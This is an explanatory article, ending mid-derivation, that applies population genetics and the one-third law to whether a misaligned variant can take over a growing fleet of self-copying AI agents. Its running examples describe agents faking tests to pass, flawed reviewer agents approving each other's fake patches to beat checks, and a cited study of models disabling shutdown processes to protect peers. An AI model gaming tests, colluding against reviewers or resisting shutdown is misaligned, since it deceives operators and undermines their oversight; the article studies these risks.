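# Can a misaligned variant take over a growing population of self-copying AI agents? Fixation, growth and the one-third law

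## What would it mean for a misaligned variant to take over a population of AI agents?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of how types spread through a population when an individual's success depends on who else is in it. Biologists developed it for animals, cells and genes. One standard problem is to calculate the chance that, after a single deviant appears in an otherwise uniform population, everyone alive eventually descends from it. The same problem arises for software agents that copy themselves or that people copy. It becomes a safety problem when the deviant is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its operators intended.

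Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of a coding agent to fix bugs. Each copy occupies one slot, which is enough computing power to run one agent. Ninety-nine of them try to fix the bugs. The hundredth has an extra line in its standing instructions that makes it try to get the automatic tests to pass, whether or not the bug is gone. Now and then an agent crashes, and a scheduling program fills the empty slot by copying one of the agents still running, including its instructions. Nobody checks the instructions, so every copy of the flawed agent has the same flaw.

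The hundred agents are the population. Ninety-nine of them belong to the *resident* type, which here is the aligned one. The flawed agent is the *variant*, and its *share*, x, is the fraction of the population that belongs to its type, which starts at 0.01. An agent's *payoff* is what it gains from its work and its dealings with other agents, such as the number of bug reports it closes. Its *fitness* is its success at getting copied and keeping its slot. A higher payoff doesn't always raise fitness. Closing more reports greatly raises an agent's fitness if the scheduler always copies the agent with the most closed reports, but has no effect if the scheduler picks agents to copy at random. *Selection strength* measures how much a difference in payoff changes which agents replace which others.

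If the scheduler picks at random, the company has what biologists call a Moran process. In each step, as *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (2025) describes it, a randomly chosen individual reproduces and then displaces another. With one variant among a hundred agents, the next step has a 1 in 100 chance of raising the number of variants to two and the same chance of eliminating the variant. These random changes in the variant's share are called *drift*, which *Population Genetics with Fluctuating Population Sizes* (2016) treats as an unbiased random walk whose effect is stronger in smaller populations. The walk ends when the variant either goes extinct or reaches *fixation*, meaning that every agent descends from it. The chance that a single variant reaches fixation is its *fixation probability*. Under pure drift this is 1 in 100, because one of the original hundred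 agents must eventually become the ancestor of the whole population and each has the same chance. In a population of N, it is 1/N. A variant with a fixation probability above this neutral benchmark is favored by *selection*, the tendency of fitter types to gain share.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built something close to this company in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and observed drift and selection separately. They ran twenty agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic, all on the same language model and differing only in their standing instructions. In the neutral version, two randomly chosen agents lost their slots each round, and the newcomers inherited instructions from randomly chosen agents. On average, only 6.7 of the twenty founders still had descendants at the end, and the other lines had died out purely by chance. In another version, agents were charged for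 every token (word fragment) they wrote but not for wrong answers, and none of them knew the payment rule. Newcomers with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced agents that went bankrupt. About as many agents left per round as in the neutral version, yet the whole final population descended from one founder in eight of ten runs, compared with none of the ten neutral runs. Meanwhile, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent.

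### When natural selection operates

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions for natural selection that do not depend on biology: individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in fitness (heredity). The coding agents have variation because of the extra line, and heredity because the scheduler copies instructions. They have differential fitness only if the flaw affects which agents are copied or lose a slot. If it doesn't, the flaw can still spread to the whole population, but by drift rather than selection.

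Lewontin's wording was a little too strict because it required fitness itself to be heritable. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that a heritable trait is enough. Suppose the flawed agent exploits a loophole in the scheduler and the company closes it a week later. The copies made that week lose their advantage but still have the flaw, so there are more flawed agents than before.

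Meeting all the conditions does not guarantee change, either. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case, due to Robert Brandon, in which a trait is heritable and raises fitness, but offspring tend to have slightly less of it than their parents, which exactly cancels the gain from selection. Something similar could happen to agents whose instructions are reworded at every copying, as they were in the experiment of Pilgrim and colleagues. A population can descend from one founder and no longer share much of what the founder was like. This matters for misalignment because descent from a misaligned founder is harmless if the flaw has been lost along the way. The standard calculations avoid this complication by assuming that a variant's copies are variants too.

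Lewontin deliberately left scarcity off his list. Two bacterial strains growing in more nutrient broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. The faster strain's share of the population grows, even though neither strain takes anything from the other.

### Replacement, growth and the limits on slots

A scheduler can put an agent's copy in a slot that another agent has left, which keeps the population the same size (a *replacement event*), or in a new slot, which increases the population by one (a *growth event*). *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues, 2016) models the two kinds of event separately, which makes it possible to vary the speed of growth without changing the competition.

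With one flawed agent in 100, a replacement that changes the number of flawed agents moves their share to 2/100 or zero, while a growth event moves it to 2/101 or 1/101. Growth can dilute a type but can't eliminate it, so extinction and fixation happen only through replacement. Growth also weakens drift, because each replacement changes the share by less in a larger population. Ashcroft and colleagues chose to let both types grow at the same rate per individual, so growth doesn't change either type's share on average and all the selection happens in replacement. In Lewontin's broth, all the selection happens in growth.

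Agents have no reason to displace one another unless something limits the number of slots. One possible limit is shared compute. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so population size is a measure of compute. When the hardware is full, a new copy has to take another agent's share. The other limit is how many agents people choose to deploy. The company may have spare machines but want only a hundred coding agents, so agents compete to be kept. Fitness depends on acquiring compute under the first limit and on impressing whoever decides under the second. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from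 an open environment. The two distinctions match only roughly, since humans can also ration compute. Either limit can rise over time, through new hardware or new demand, and then some new copies add to the population while others replace existing agents.

### Three outcomes that "takeover" can describe

In the strictest sense, a variant takes over when it reaches fixation, meaning that no resident agents are left. The scheduler then has no aligned agent to copy, so the change is permanent unless a new mutation or a human with a backup reverses it. In a looser sense, the variant takes over when its share of the population approaches one, so that it does nearly all the work while some residents survive. In the loosest sense, it persists in large numbers but remains a small share of the population.

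In a population of constant size with no new mutations, the variant eventually either dies out or reaches fixation, so it cannot stay forever at a small share or just short of fixation. This can take a very long time if the variant does best when it is rare, because selection keeps pulling it back to an intermediate share.

In a growing population, a variant can meet some of the three standards but not others. Godfrey-Smith gives an example with two types that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. If one fast variant starts among ninety-nine slow residents and the number of slots is unlimited, the variants outnumber the residents within two weeks. After thirty days there are more than a billion variants and 3.2 million residents, so the variants' share is 99.7 percent. This is a takeover by the looser standard but not by the strict one, since no resident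 line has died out and there are far more residents than at the start.

The third outcome requires no advantage. Wienand, Lechner and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Selective Evolution of Growing Populations*, grew two equally fast strains of a soil bacterium together in 120 small wells for eleven hours, during which the populations grew exponentially and hardly any cells died. The mix in each well shifted at random at first and then stopped changing. The number of wells that ended with a single strain matched, within statistical error, the number expected from chance in the initial filling. The same mathematics describes an urn from which somebody repeatedly draws a marble at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red marble and ninety-nine blue ones, the final share of red is 1 percent on average, and the chance that it ends above 5 percent is about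 0.6 percent. The flawed coding agent would stay a small minority in such a population. But 1 percent of a million agents is ten thousand agents that fake their tests, and a company might well care more about that number than about the share.

When a variant has no advantage or handicap, whether one type must eventually take over depends on how fast the population grows. *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* (Ferretti and Ribeca, 2023) proves that the outcome depends on whether 1/N, added up over all future time, is infinite or finite, because drift at any moment is proportional to 1/N, where N is the population size. The total is infinite if the population stays constant or grows no faster than linearly, and one type then always ends up alone. Under exponential growth the total is finite, and both types may remain forever. For one variant among a hundred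 agents, with the population growing exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per generation, the paper's formula gives a chance of permanent coexistence of at least 3.6 percent, compared with a 1 percent chance of fixation for the same variant at constant population size.

### Misalignment and fitness

Nothing so far depends on the variant being misaligned. Misalignment describes what an agent pursues, and selection acts only on how well the agent gets copied. But there are good arguments that misaligned agents tend to get copied more. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions and that the most successful of them will tend to be selfish, partly because an agent can spread just by appearing useful. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, models this pressure. AI agents farm, trade, and divide their output between humans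 and the expansion of their own farms. A fixed number of farms dies each period, and agents take over the vacant ones in proportion to what they invested in expansion. An agent cannot invest what it gives to humans, so agents that give less get copied more. In Chassang's simulation with language models, populations of simple altruists soon lost their altruism.

But people can shift selection towards alignment. In the model of Lo and Zhao, an aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve humans. Humans reward aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, and a reward is worth a fraction B of an instance's normal yield. Selection favours full alignment when s is above one half and (2s − 1)B is at least c. If alignment takes a fifth of an agent's resources and the reward is worth half its yield, humans have to be right at least 70 percent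 of the time. If they reward at random, selection favours no alignment. The same flaw can therefore help an agent in one company and harm it in another, depending on how well people there check.

A misaligned variant may also do well only when it is common. Suppose the coding agents review each other's work. An honest agent closes one bug report an hour, whoever reviews it. A flawed agent skips the hard part and writes two patches an hour, but only flawed reviewers approve them, so it closes 2x reports an hour when a share x of the reviewers is flawed. It closes almost none when flawed agents are rare, but outperforms honest agents once more than half of the population is flawed. Game theorists call this a *coordination game* because each type outperforms the other when it is common enough. The share of flawed agents at which the advantage switches, here one half, is the *tipping share* x*.

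Aligned agents can create such a game themselves. Some of Chassang's agents share with humans and refuse to trade with any agent that does not apply the same rule. A lone selfish agent among these enforcers finds no partners and cannot expand. But when the enforcers become a minority, their rule leaves them with few agents to trade with. In the simulation, they maintained alignment for longer than simple altruists did, but it collapsed more steeply once there were enough selfish agents.

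A variant of this kind has the most difficulty at the start, when a single misaligned agent is far below its tipping share. Below that share, selection works against the variant, and only random drift can carry it past. In populations of constant size, the one-third law gives the condition under which selection still raises the variant's overall chance of taking over. For a growing population of AI agents, the questions are how likely a single misaligned agent is to take over and whether one third remains the dividing line.

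The mathematics for both comes from biology. Traditional models there generally assume a constant population size, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*. Researchers have begun to apply these models to language model agents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulates Moran processes with twelve agents whose attitudes are aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and stops when one attitude reaches fixation. Those populations also have a constant size.

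## How likely is takeover when the variant's advantage is the same at any share, and what does growth change?

The simplest kind of flaw helps or harms an agent by the same amount no matter how many other agents have it. In the coding company, an agent that fakes its tests might close a few more reports than an honest agent, whether it is the only faker or one of ninety-nine. We can then describe the variant with one number, its *relative fitness* r, which is its fitness divided by the resident's. If r = 1.1, the scheduler is 10 percent more likely to copy a given flawed agent than a given honest one.

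### One step of the Moran process

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, picture the Moran process as a roulette wheel on which each individual has a slice proportional to its fitness. One spin picks the agent to copy. A second draw, with equal chances for all agents, picks the one that the copy replaces. The two draws repeat until only one type is left.

With one flawed agent of fitness 1.1 and ninety-nine honest agents of fitness 1, the fields add up to 100.1. The number of flawed agents rises to two if the wheel lands on the flawed agent (a chance of 1.1/100.1) and the second draw picks an honest one (99/100), which happens in 1.09 percent of steps. The number falls to zero if the wheel lands on an honest agent (99/100.1) and the second draw picks the flawed one (1/100), which happens in 0.99 percent of steps. In the other 98 percent, an agent replaces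 one of its own type, so the number stays at one.

The number of flawed agents rises with chance T⁺ and falls with chance T⁻. The ratio T⁻/T⁺ is 1/r, which is 1/1.1 here. With i flawed agents in a population of N, both chances are proportional to i(N − i). That factor cancels in the ratio, so the ratio stays the same as the variant spreads.

### From one step to the chance of fixation

Let φ(i) be the chance that the variant reaches fixation when it has i agents. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. For any number in between, one step leads to i − 1, i or i + 1 agents, and the chance of fixation continues from there:

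φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ(i) + T⁺(i) φ(i + 1)

Traulsen and Hauert rearrange this into a statement about what each additional agent is worth:

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = [T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)] × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

The first agent is worth φ(1), since φ(0) is zero. The second is worth φ(1) times the ratio at i = 1, the third is worth that amount times the ratio at i = 2, and so on. All N of these gains have to add up to 1, because they lead from certain extinction to certain fixation. Solving for φ(1) gives the fixation probability of a single variant:

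φ(1) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ≤ₖ T⁻(i)/T⁺(i))

Here k runs from 1 to N − 1, and Π multiplies the ratios for all i up to k. The derivation assumes only that the population size is fixed and that the number of variant agents changes by at most one per step. The ratios can vary with the variant's share, so the formula also covers games in which an agent's payoff depends on the mix of agents in the population.

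When the ratio is always 1/r, the sum is a geometric series and the formula shortens to

φ(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

When r = 1, all N terms of the series equal 1, so the chance of takeover is the neutral benchmark, 1/N. For a hundred agents, that is 0.01. In a population of that size, a flawed agent with r = 1.1 has a chance of about 0.091, and one with r = 0.9 has a chance of about 0.000003, or one in 340,000.

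So a 10 percent advantage makes takeover nine times as likely, while a 10 percent handicap makes it more than three thousand times less likely. The gains per agent explain this asymmetry. With r = 1.1, each additional flawed agent adds 9 percent less to the chance of takeover than the one before, so most of that chance comes from the first few copies. With r = 0.9, each adds 11 percent more than the one before, so almost all of the gain comes when the variant has nearly taken over, and it has to get that far despite its handicap.

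Meyer and Shnerb (2018), in *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment*, give a shortcut for the favored case, where the variant's advantage is s = r − 1. While the variant has fewer than about 1/s agents, chance dominates and its number drifts almost as if it were neutral. Above 1/s, selection dominates and fixation is nearly assured. The variant's chance of fixation is therefore roughly its chance of drifting from one agent to 1/s agents, which is s. In the example, 1/s is ten agents. The exact formula gives a variant that has reached ten agents a 61 percent chance of fixation, and one that has reached thirty a 94 percent chance, so the shortcut overstates the chance of fixation at 1/s but soon becomes accurate above it.

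That argument does not depend on the population size N. A flawed agent with a 10 percent advantage has a 9 percent chance of taking over whether there are a hundred agents or a million. A neutral variant's chance is 1/N, and a handicapped variant's chance falls exponentially as N grows. Whether a fitness difference s counts as small also depends on N, with the dividing line roughly where N times s equals one. With a hundred agents, an advantage of 1 percent raises the chance of takeover only from 1 to 1.6 percent, and a handicap of 1 percent lowers it to 0.6 percent. With ten thousand agents, the same advantage makes takeover about a hundred times as likely as under pure drift, and the same handicap makes it practically impossible.

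Ashcroft and colleagues use a rule under which an agent whose payoff is higher by Δ wins a replacement contest with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β is the selection strength. The ratio T⁻/T⁺ is then exp(−βΔ), so the formula holds exactly with r = exp(βΔ). At β = 0.1, an agent that closes one more report per hour than its rivals has a relative fitness r of about 1.105.

### How long fixation takes

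Traulsen and Hauert derive the average time to fixation by the same step-by-step reasoning. Their formula gives an average of N(N − 1) steps for a neutral variant that takes over, which is 9,900 replacements for a hundred agents. If one agent crashes every hour, that takes more than thirteen months. Lines that die out last about 420 replacements on average, or two and a half weeks.

An advantage shortens a successful takeover. With r = 1.1, taking over a hundred slots takes about 5,600 replacements. The difference is much larger in big populations. If a generation is N replacements, so that each slot is replaced once on average, a successful takeover of ten thousand slots takes about ten thousand generations for a neutral variant and about 155 for one with a 10 percent advantage.

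A handicap also makes takeover faster when it happens. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* confirms an older result that, at constant population size, harmful and beneficial variants with equally large effects take equally long on average to reach fixation. A handicapped variant hardly ever takes over, and when it does, it has had an unusually quick run of luck, because a slower run would have given selection time to eliminate it.

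### What growth does to a variant's chances

If a company deploys more agents every month, the number of slots will not stay at a hundred for thirteen months. The biologist Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that a favorable variant is more likely to take over if the population is growing and less likely to if it is shrinking. Otto and Whitlock (1997) calculate the size of this effect in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*.

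They follow only the variant's own line of descent, which is accurate while the variant is rare and the population large. Time passes in generations. In a population of constant size, each variant leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, with an average of 1 + s. Its line dies out if the lines of all those copies die out, including the case in which there are none. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent chance events), the survival probability P satisfies

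1 − P = exp[−(1 + s)P]

For small s the solution is approximately 2s, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane found in 1927. The Moran process gives s instead because some agents happen to keep their slots for a long time and get copied many times. This makes luck more important and halves a favored variant's chance of taking over.

If the population grows by a fraction g each generation, all agents leave more copies, and the variant's average number of copies rises to (1 + s)(1 + g), or roughly 1 + s + g. The survival probability becomes approximately 2(s + g). Growth therefore helps a line survive as much as an extra advantage of the same size would, because a founder with more copies is less likely to lose them all by accident.

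Growth helps variants with a slight advantage the most. With growth of 1 percent per generation, Otto and Whitlock calculate a survival probability of 2.2 percent for a variant with an advantage of 0.1 percent, about eleven times the probability without growth. For a variant with an advantage of 5 percent, the probability rises only from about 9.4 to 11.2 percent. The approximation 2(s + g), where s is the advantage and g is the growth rate, is good when both are well below 0.1 and their sum is positive.

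Exponential growth cannot last, and Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta had already treated a population that levels off in 1974. It follows logistic growth: it expands at a rate of nearly g while small and slows down as it approaches a maximum size K. Otto and Whitlock reduce their result to a simple expression for a variant that appears when the population has N members:

P ≈ 2sK(s + g) / (sK + gN)

Suppose a company is expanding towards 10,000 coding agents at an initial rate of 5 percent per generation, and a flaw gives a 1 percent advantage. If the flaw appears in the pilot deployment, when there are 100 agents, it has an 11.4 percent chance of taking over, almost six times the 2 percent chance it would have at full size. If it appears when there are 5,000 agents, the chance is 3.4 percent.

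A larger population also produces more flaws, so most successful ones need not start in the pilot. If every copy has the same small chance of gaining a flaw, 10,000 agents produce a hundred times as many newly flawed agents per generation as 100 agents do. Otto and Whitlock multiply the number of new variants by each one's chance of taking over and call the result the fixation flux. In the example, the full-sized population still produces about eighteen times as many successful variants per generation as the pilot.

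Future growth can also affect a variant's chance of taking over. If the population doubles in a single generation, a variant that appears just before the doubling has twice the usual chance. The earlier a variant appears, the smaller this effect, which fades at rate s. For an advantage of 1 percent, Otto and Whitlock's equation gives a variant that appears a hundred generations before the doubling a chance about 22 percent higher than usual. A variant with a large advantage either dies out or becomes established quickly, so only changes in population size soon after it appears affect its chance.

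Some fleets grow and shrink repeatedly, for instance with demand. In 1967 Warren Ewens showed that a variant's chance of takeover is then about 2s times the harmonic mean of the population sizes, divided by the size when the variant appears. The harmonic mean lies close to the smallest sizes. If a fleet alternates every generation between 100 and 1,000 agents, its harmonic mean is 182. A variant with a 1 percent advantage then has a 3.6 percent chance of takeover if it appears when the fleet has 100 agents, and a 0.36 percent chance if it appears when the fleet has 1,000. The formula is reliable only if the cycles are short compared with 1/s generations.

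Growth makes takeover more likely for a variant with an advantage and less likely for one with a handicap. Otto and Whitlock simulated a million populations for each setting, starting with 100 members and one variant and running until the variant had replaced everyone or disappeared. When the population stayed at 100, a variant with a 1 percent advantage took over in 2.3 percent of runs, and one with a 1 percent handicap did so in 0.30 percent. When the population grew to 200, the figures were 3.6 and 0.09 percent. When it shrank to 50, they were 1.6 and 0.55 percent. A handicapped variant can take over only through drift, and growth both weakens drift and adds residents that the variant must replace.

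Ashcroft and colleagues report the same pattern for power-law growth. In their simulations, faster growth led a variant that was always fitter to reach fixation more often, and one that was always less fit to do so less often. They left out the data because they considered the result unspectacular, so the sizes of these effects are unknown. Their finding agrees with the simulations of Otto and Whitlock, which use a different growth law and a different model of reproduction.

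### Escape without takeover

The formula 2(s + g) gives an impossible chance of fixation for a variant with no advantage. With s = 0 it gives 2g, so a neutral flaw in a population that grows by 1 percent per generation would have a 2 percent chance of fixation, whether the population starts with a hundred agents or a million. A million neutral agents cannot each have that chance, because at most one of them can become the ancestor of everyone.

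The explanation is that Otto and Whitlock count a variant as fixed if it still has descendants after a very long time. In a population of constant size, a line that lasts forever has replaced all others, so this definition is equivalent to taking over. But in a population that never stops growing, a line can survive forever without taking over.

A hypothetical example, not taken from these papers, shows the difference. A company starts with a hundred agents. Each agent takes over slots from others at a rate of 1/2 per day and loses its own slot at the same rate. Each is also copied into new slots at a rate of 0.1 per day, so the population doubles about once a week. One of the hundred agents has a flaw that doesn't affect any of these rates.

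While the flawed line is rare, it gains agents at a rate of 0.6 per agent and loses them at a rate of 0.5. The first event is therefore a loss with probability 5/11 and a gain with probability 6/11. After a gain there are two agents, and the lines of both have to die out. The probability D that the whole line dies out satisfies

D = 5/11 + (6/11) D²

The solution is D = 5/6, so a neutral flaw in this company has a 1/6 chance, or about 17 percent, of persisting forever. Its expected final share is still 1 percent, because neither replacement nor growth favors either type. Since five out of six such flaws die out, the final share of those that survive must average about 6 percent. If the company stayed at a hundred agents, a neutral takeover would take about 200 days. By then the growing company would have almost fifty billion agents, so the flaw cannot realistically reach fixation.

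*Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution* (Bozic, Gerold and Nowak, 2016) derives the same kind of result for tumors, in which most mutations don't affect how fast a cell divides. If cells divide at rate b and die at rate d, a new line dies out with probability d/b. This ratio also determines how likely a surviving line is to take over. The first mutation whose line survives has about a 4 percent chance of eventually being in every cell in fast-growing tumors with a ratio of 0.72, and a 60 percent chance in very slow-growing ones with a ratio of 0.99. Rapid growth lets more lines survive but makes it less likely that any of them takes over.

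A flawed line can escape extinction even when selection works against it. Suppose the flawed agents take over slots at a rate of 0.48 and lose them at a rate of 0.52, with the same growth as before. Their line now gains agents at a rate of 0.58 and loses them at 0.52, so it survives with a probability of 0.06/0.58, or about 10 percent. The line grows by about 6 percent per day on average, while the company grows by 10 percent, so the line's share shrinks towards zero. After a hundred days the company has about 2.2 million agents. If the flawed line has survived, it has about 3,900 of them on average, less than 0.2 percent. In a company that stayed at a hundred agents, the same flaw would have taken over with a probability of about 3 in 100,000 and otherwise vanished.

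With the two rates swapped, selection favors the flaw:

| Flawed agents take / lose slots at a daily rate of | Chance of fixation with a constant 100 agents | Chance that the line survives with 10 percent daily growth | Share of a surviving line in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 / 0.48 | 7.7% | 23% | approaches 100% |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 1% | 17% | about 6% on average |
| 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.003% | 10% | approaches 0% |

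In the first row, growth triples the variant's chance of dominating the company but also prevents fixation. Once nearly all agents are flawed, an honest agent takes over slots at a rate of 0.48 and loses them at a rate of 0.52, but it still gets copied into new slots at a rate of 0.1. The number of honest agents therefore rises by about 6 percent a day even as their share falls, so the company always has an honest agent left to copy.

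This is compatible with the finding that growth helps a fitter variant reach fixation, because the effect depends on how fast the population grows. Honest agents die out only if they lose slots to flawed ones faster than growth adds new slots, which in this example means growth below 4 percent a day. At 2 percent a day, a favored line has an 11 percent chance of surviving, compared with 7.7 percent without growth, and if it survives, it replaces all the other agents. Above 4 percent a day, survival is even more likely, but the line no longer reaches fixation. Ashcroft and colleagues chose a growth law under which the growth rate per agent falls towards zero over time, so selection always outpaces growth eventually, and a fitter variant that survives can take over. Growth in a real company also ends at some point, so the honest agents are safe only while the expansion lasts.

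### A variant that fills new slots faster

So far, as in the model of Ashcroft and colleagues, flawed agents have had no advantage in filling new slots. But a flawed agent might well be better at getting itself deployed than at displacing others. Suppose there are no replacements, and each honest agent copies itself into new slots at a rate of 0.10 per day and each flawed one at a rate of 0.12. The ratio of flawed to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows on average in proportion to exp(0.02t), where t is the number of days.

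The ratio of flawed to honest agents grows exponentially, but the whole population grows faster and can fill every slot before the flawed agents catch up. They would need about 230 days to match the honest agents in number, and by then there would be almost a trillion honest agents. If the company has room for a million agents, it fills up after about 92 days, when the flawed agents' share is about 6 percent. That share depends on how many times over the population grows and on the ratio of the two copying speeds. If the honest agents multiply by 10,000 and the flawed ones are copied 1.2 times as fast, the flawed ones multiply by 10,000 to the power of 1.2, or about 63,000. If the flawed agents were copied twice as fast as the honest ones, they would have about 91 percent of the million slots by the time all were filled.

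Copying errors can cancel such a growth advantage. In *Non-genetic variability*, Levien, Min and colleagues (2020) analyze two types of cell that grow at different rates and sometimes turn into each other. If switching is rare compared with growth, the faster type eventually makes up almost the entire population. If switching is frequent, the switching rates determine the mix and the difference in growth rates hardly matters. In this model, the flaw's share among the coding agents grows only if flawed agents turn back into honest ones at a rate below 0.02 per day, the difference between the two growth rates.

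Honest agents start to disappear only when the slots run out. The constant-size formula then applies, but the variant starts with 60,000 agents instead of one. If the flaw has no effect on replacement, the variant's chance of fixation is 6 percent. If the flaw gives an advantage of even 1 percent, fixation is practically certain, because 60,000 agents are far more than the hundred or so that such a variant needs to be safe from dying out by chance. With a 1 percent handicap, extinction is practically certain, and the growth phase only delays it.

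A fleet may expand and contract repeatedly. Meyer and Shnerb (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics in populations with fluctuating size*, model a population that jumps between a large and a small size. A variant has one selection advantage while the size is constant and another while new slots are being filled. They show that the two combine into a single effective advantage, in which growth phases count for more when they are more frequent. Suppose a fleet alternately halves and doubles, stays at each size for two generations on average, and cuts agents at random. A flaw with a 1 percent disadvantage in ordinary replacement but a 10 percent advantage in claiming new slots then has an effective advantage of 0.25 percent. If the fleet stays at each size for four generations on average instead, the same flaw has an effective disadvantage of about 0.4 percent.

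## What is the one-third law, and why one third?

An agent that evades monitoring does better if its monitors have the same flaw, just as the flawed coding agents need flawed reviewers. Language models already show some tendency to cover for one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it evaluated acted to protect another model, in some cases by disabling a shutdown process. An agent that takes risks for others benefits only if they do the same for it, so an agent that is the only one of its kind takes the risks and gets no help in return.

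The relative fitness r of such a flaw depends on how many other agents have it, so we need four payoffs instead of one number.

### The game and its tipping share

Suppose again that the coding agents review each other's work, and that each patch goes to a random reviewer. Flawed agents still write patches faster, but honest reviewers now catch only some of the fakes. People also spot-check a few patches, which costs each flawed agent a little no matter who reviewed its work. An honest agent still closes one report an hour. The payoffs, in reports closed per hour, are:

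| | when flawed agents review | when honest agents review |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent | a = 1.12 | b = 0.92 |
| Honest agent | c = 1 | d = 1 |

If a share x of the agents is flawed, a flawed agent earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and an honest one earns cx + d(1 − x). The difference, Δ, is

Δ(x) = (a − b − c + d)x − (d − b)

It is zero at the tipping share

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

The tipping share, x*, is the loss d − b divided by the sum of that loss and the gain a − c. Compared with an honest agent, a flawed one loses d − b when everybody else is honest and gains a − c when everybody else is flawed. Here the loss is 0.08 and the gain is 0.12, so x* is 0.4, or about forty agents out of a hundred.

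If both the loss and the gain are positive (d > b and a > c), the game is a coordination game. In one biological example, some yeast cells make the enzyme invertase. According to *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026), making it benefits them only when the share of producers is above a critical level.

Now suppose the company stops the spot checks, and each flawed agent therefore closes 0.03 more reports an hour. Then a = 1.15 and b = 0.95, so the loss shrinks to 0.05, the gain rises to 0.15, and the tipping share x* falls to 0.25. With or without the spot checks, a − b − c + d is 0.2, so the payoff difference is 0.2(x − x*) and only x* changes.

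Flawed agents can also lower the tipping share by harming honest ones. If flawed reviewers in the company with spot checks held up honest agents' patches, so that c fell from 1 to 0.95, x* would drop from 0.4 to 0.32, even though flawed agents would close no more reports than before.

An infinitely large population would have no drift to carry a single flawed agent past its tipping share, so the agent would be harmless in both versions.

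### What the law states

The one-third law comes from work on how cooperation gets started. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) studies a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Everyone always defects except for one newcomer, who plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Defectors exploit the newcomer once in each match, and it profits only when it meets another player like itself. With the paper's payoffs and matches of ten rounds on average, the tipping share for tit for tat is 1/17. The same mathematics applies when the variant that needs allies is a misaligned agent, cooperating with others like itself against their operators.

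The law concerns weak selection, meaning that drift decides most outcomes and payoffs only tilt the odds. In a large population of constant size, selection then raises a single variant's fixation probability above the neutral benchmark of 1/N if and only if

x* < 1/3

An equivalent condition on the payoffs is a + 2b > c + 2d, which can be rearranged as a − c > 2(d − b). The variant's gain among its own kind must be more than twice its loss among residents. With spot checks, the gain of 0.12 is less than twice the loss of 0.08, so selection makes takeover less likely than under pure drift. Without spot checks, the gain of 0.15 is more than twice the loss of 0.05, so selection makes takeover more likely than under pure drift.

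In the second case, selection works against the flawed agent at the start but still favors its takeover overall. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, say that selection opposes the variant *invading*, because a lone variant is less fit than the residents, but favors it *replacing* them, because its fixation probability is above 1/N.

Suppose each of N agents picks up the flaw at a small rate u, so new flawed agents appear at rate Nu. If the flaw is neutral, a fraction 1/N of them take over, so takeovers happen at rate u regardless of population size. If a flaw's chance of taking over is above the 1/N benchmark, takeovers happen at a rate higher than u.

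For a population of any size N, Nowak and colleagues give the exact condition under weak selection:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

As N grows, this condition approaches a + 2b > c + 2d. In the smallest possible population, N = 2, it reduces to b > c, because one flawed and one honest agent review each other and the flawed one has no other flawed agent to gain from. For the company without spot checks, the condition holds only if there are at least six agents. With a hundred agents, the left side is 301.75 and the right side is 297. With spot checks, the left side is 292.84, so the condition fails.

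### Deriving the law

The law follows from the general formula for the fixation probability, which depends only on the ratio T⁻/T⁺ at each number of variants. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, start from the replacement rule that Ashcroft and colleagues also use. With i variants in the population, the ratio is then exp(−βΔ(i)), where Δ(i) is the payoff difference at that point. Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so the formula becomes

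φ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−β[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(k)]))

with k running from 1 to N − 1. When selection is weak, the exponents are close to zero, and exp(−y) is approximately 1 − y. Each of the N − 1 terms in the sum is then 1 minus β times its bracket.

The next step is to count how often each payoff difference appears. Δ(1) is in all N − 1 brackets. Δ(2) is missing from the one for k = 1, so it appears N − 2 times, and in general Δ(i) appears N − i times. This gives

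φ ≈ 1 / (N − β Σᵢ (N − i)Δ(i)) ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) Σᵢ (N − i)Δ(i)

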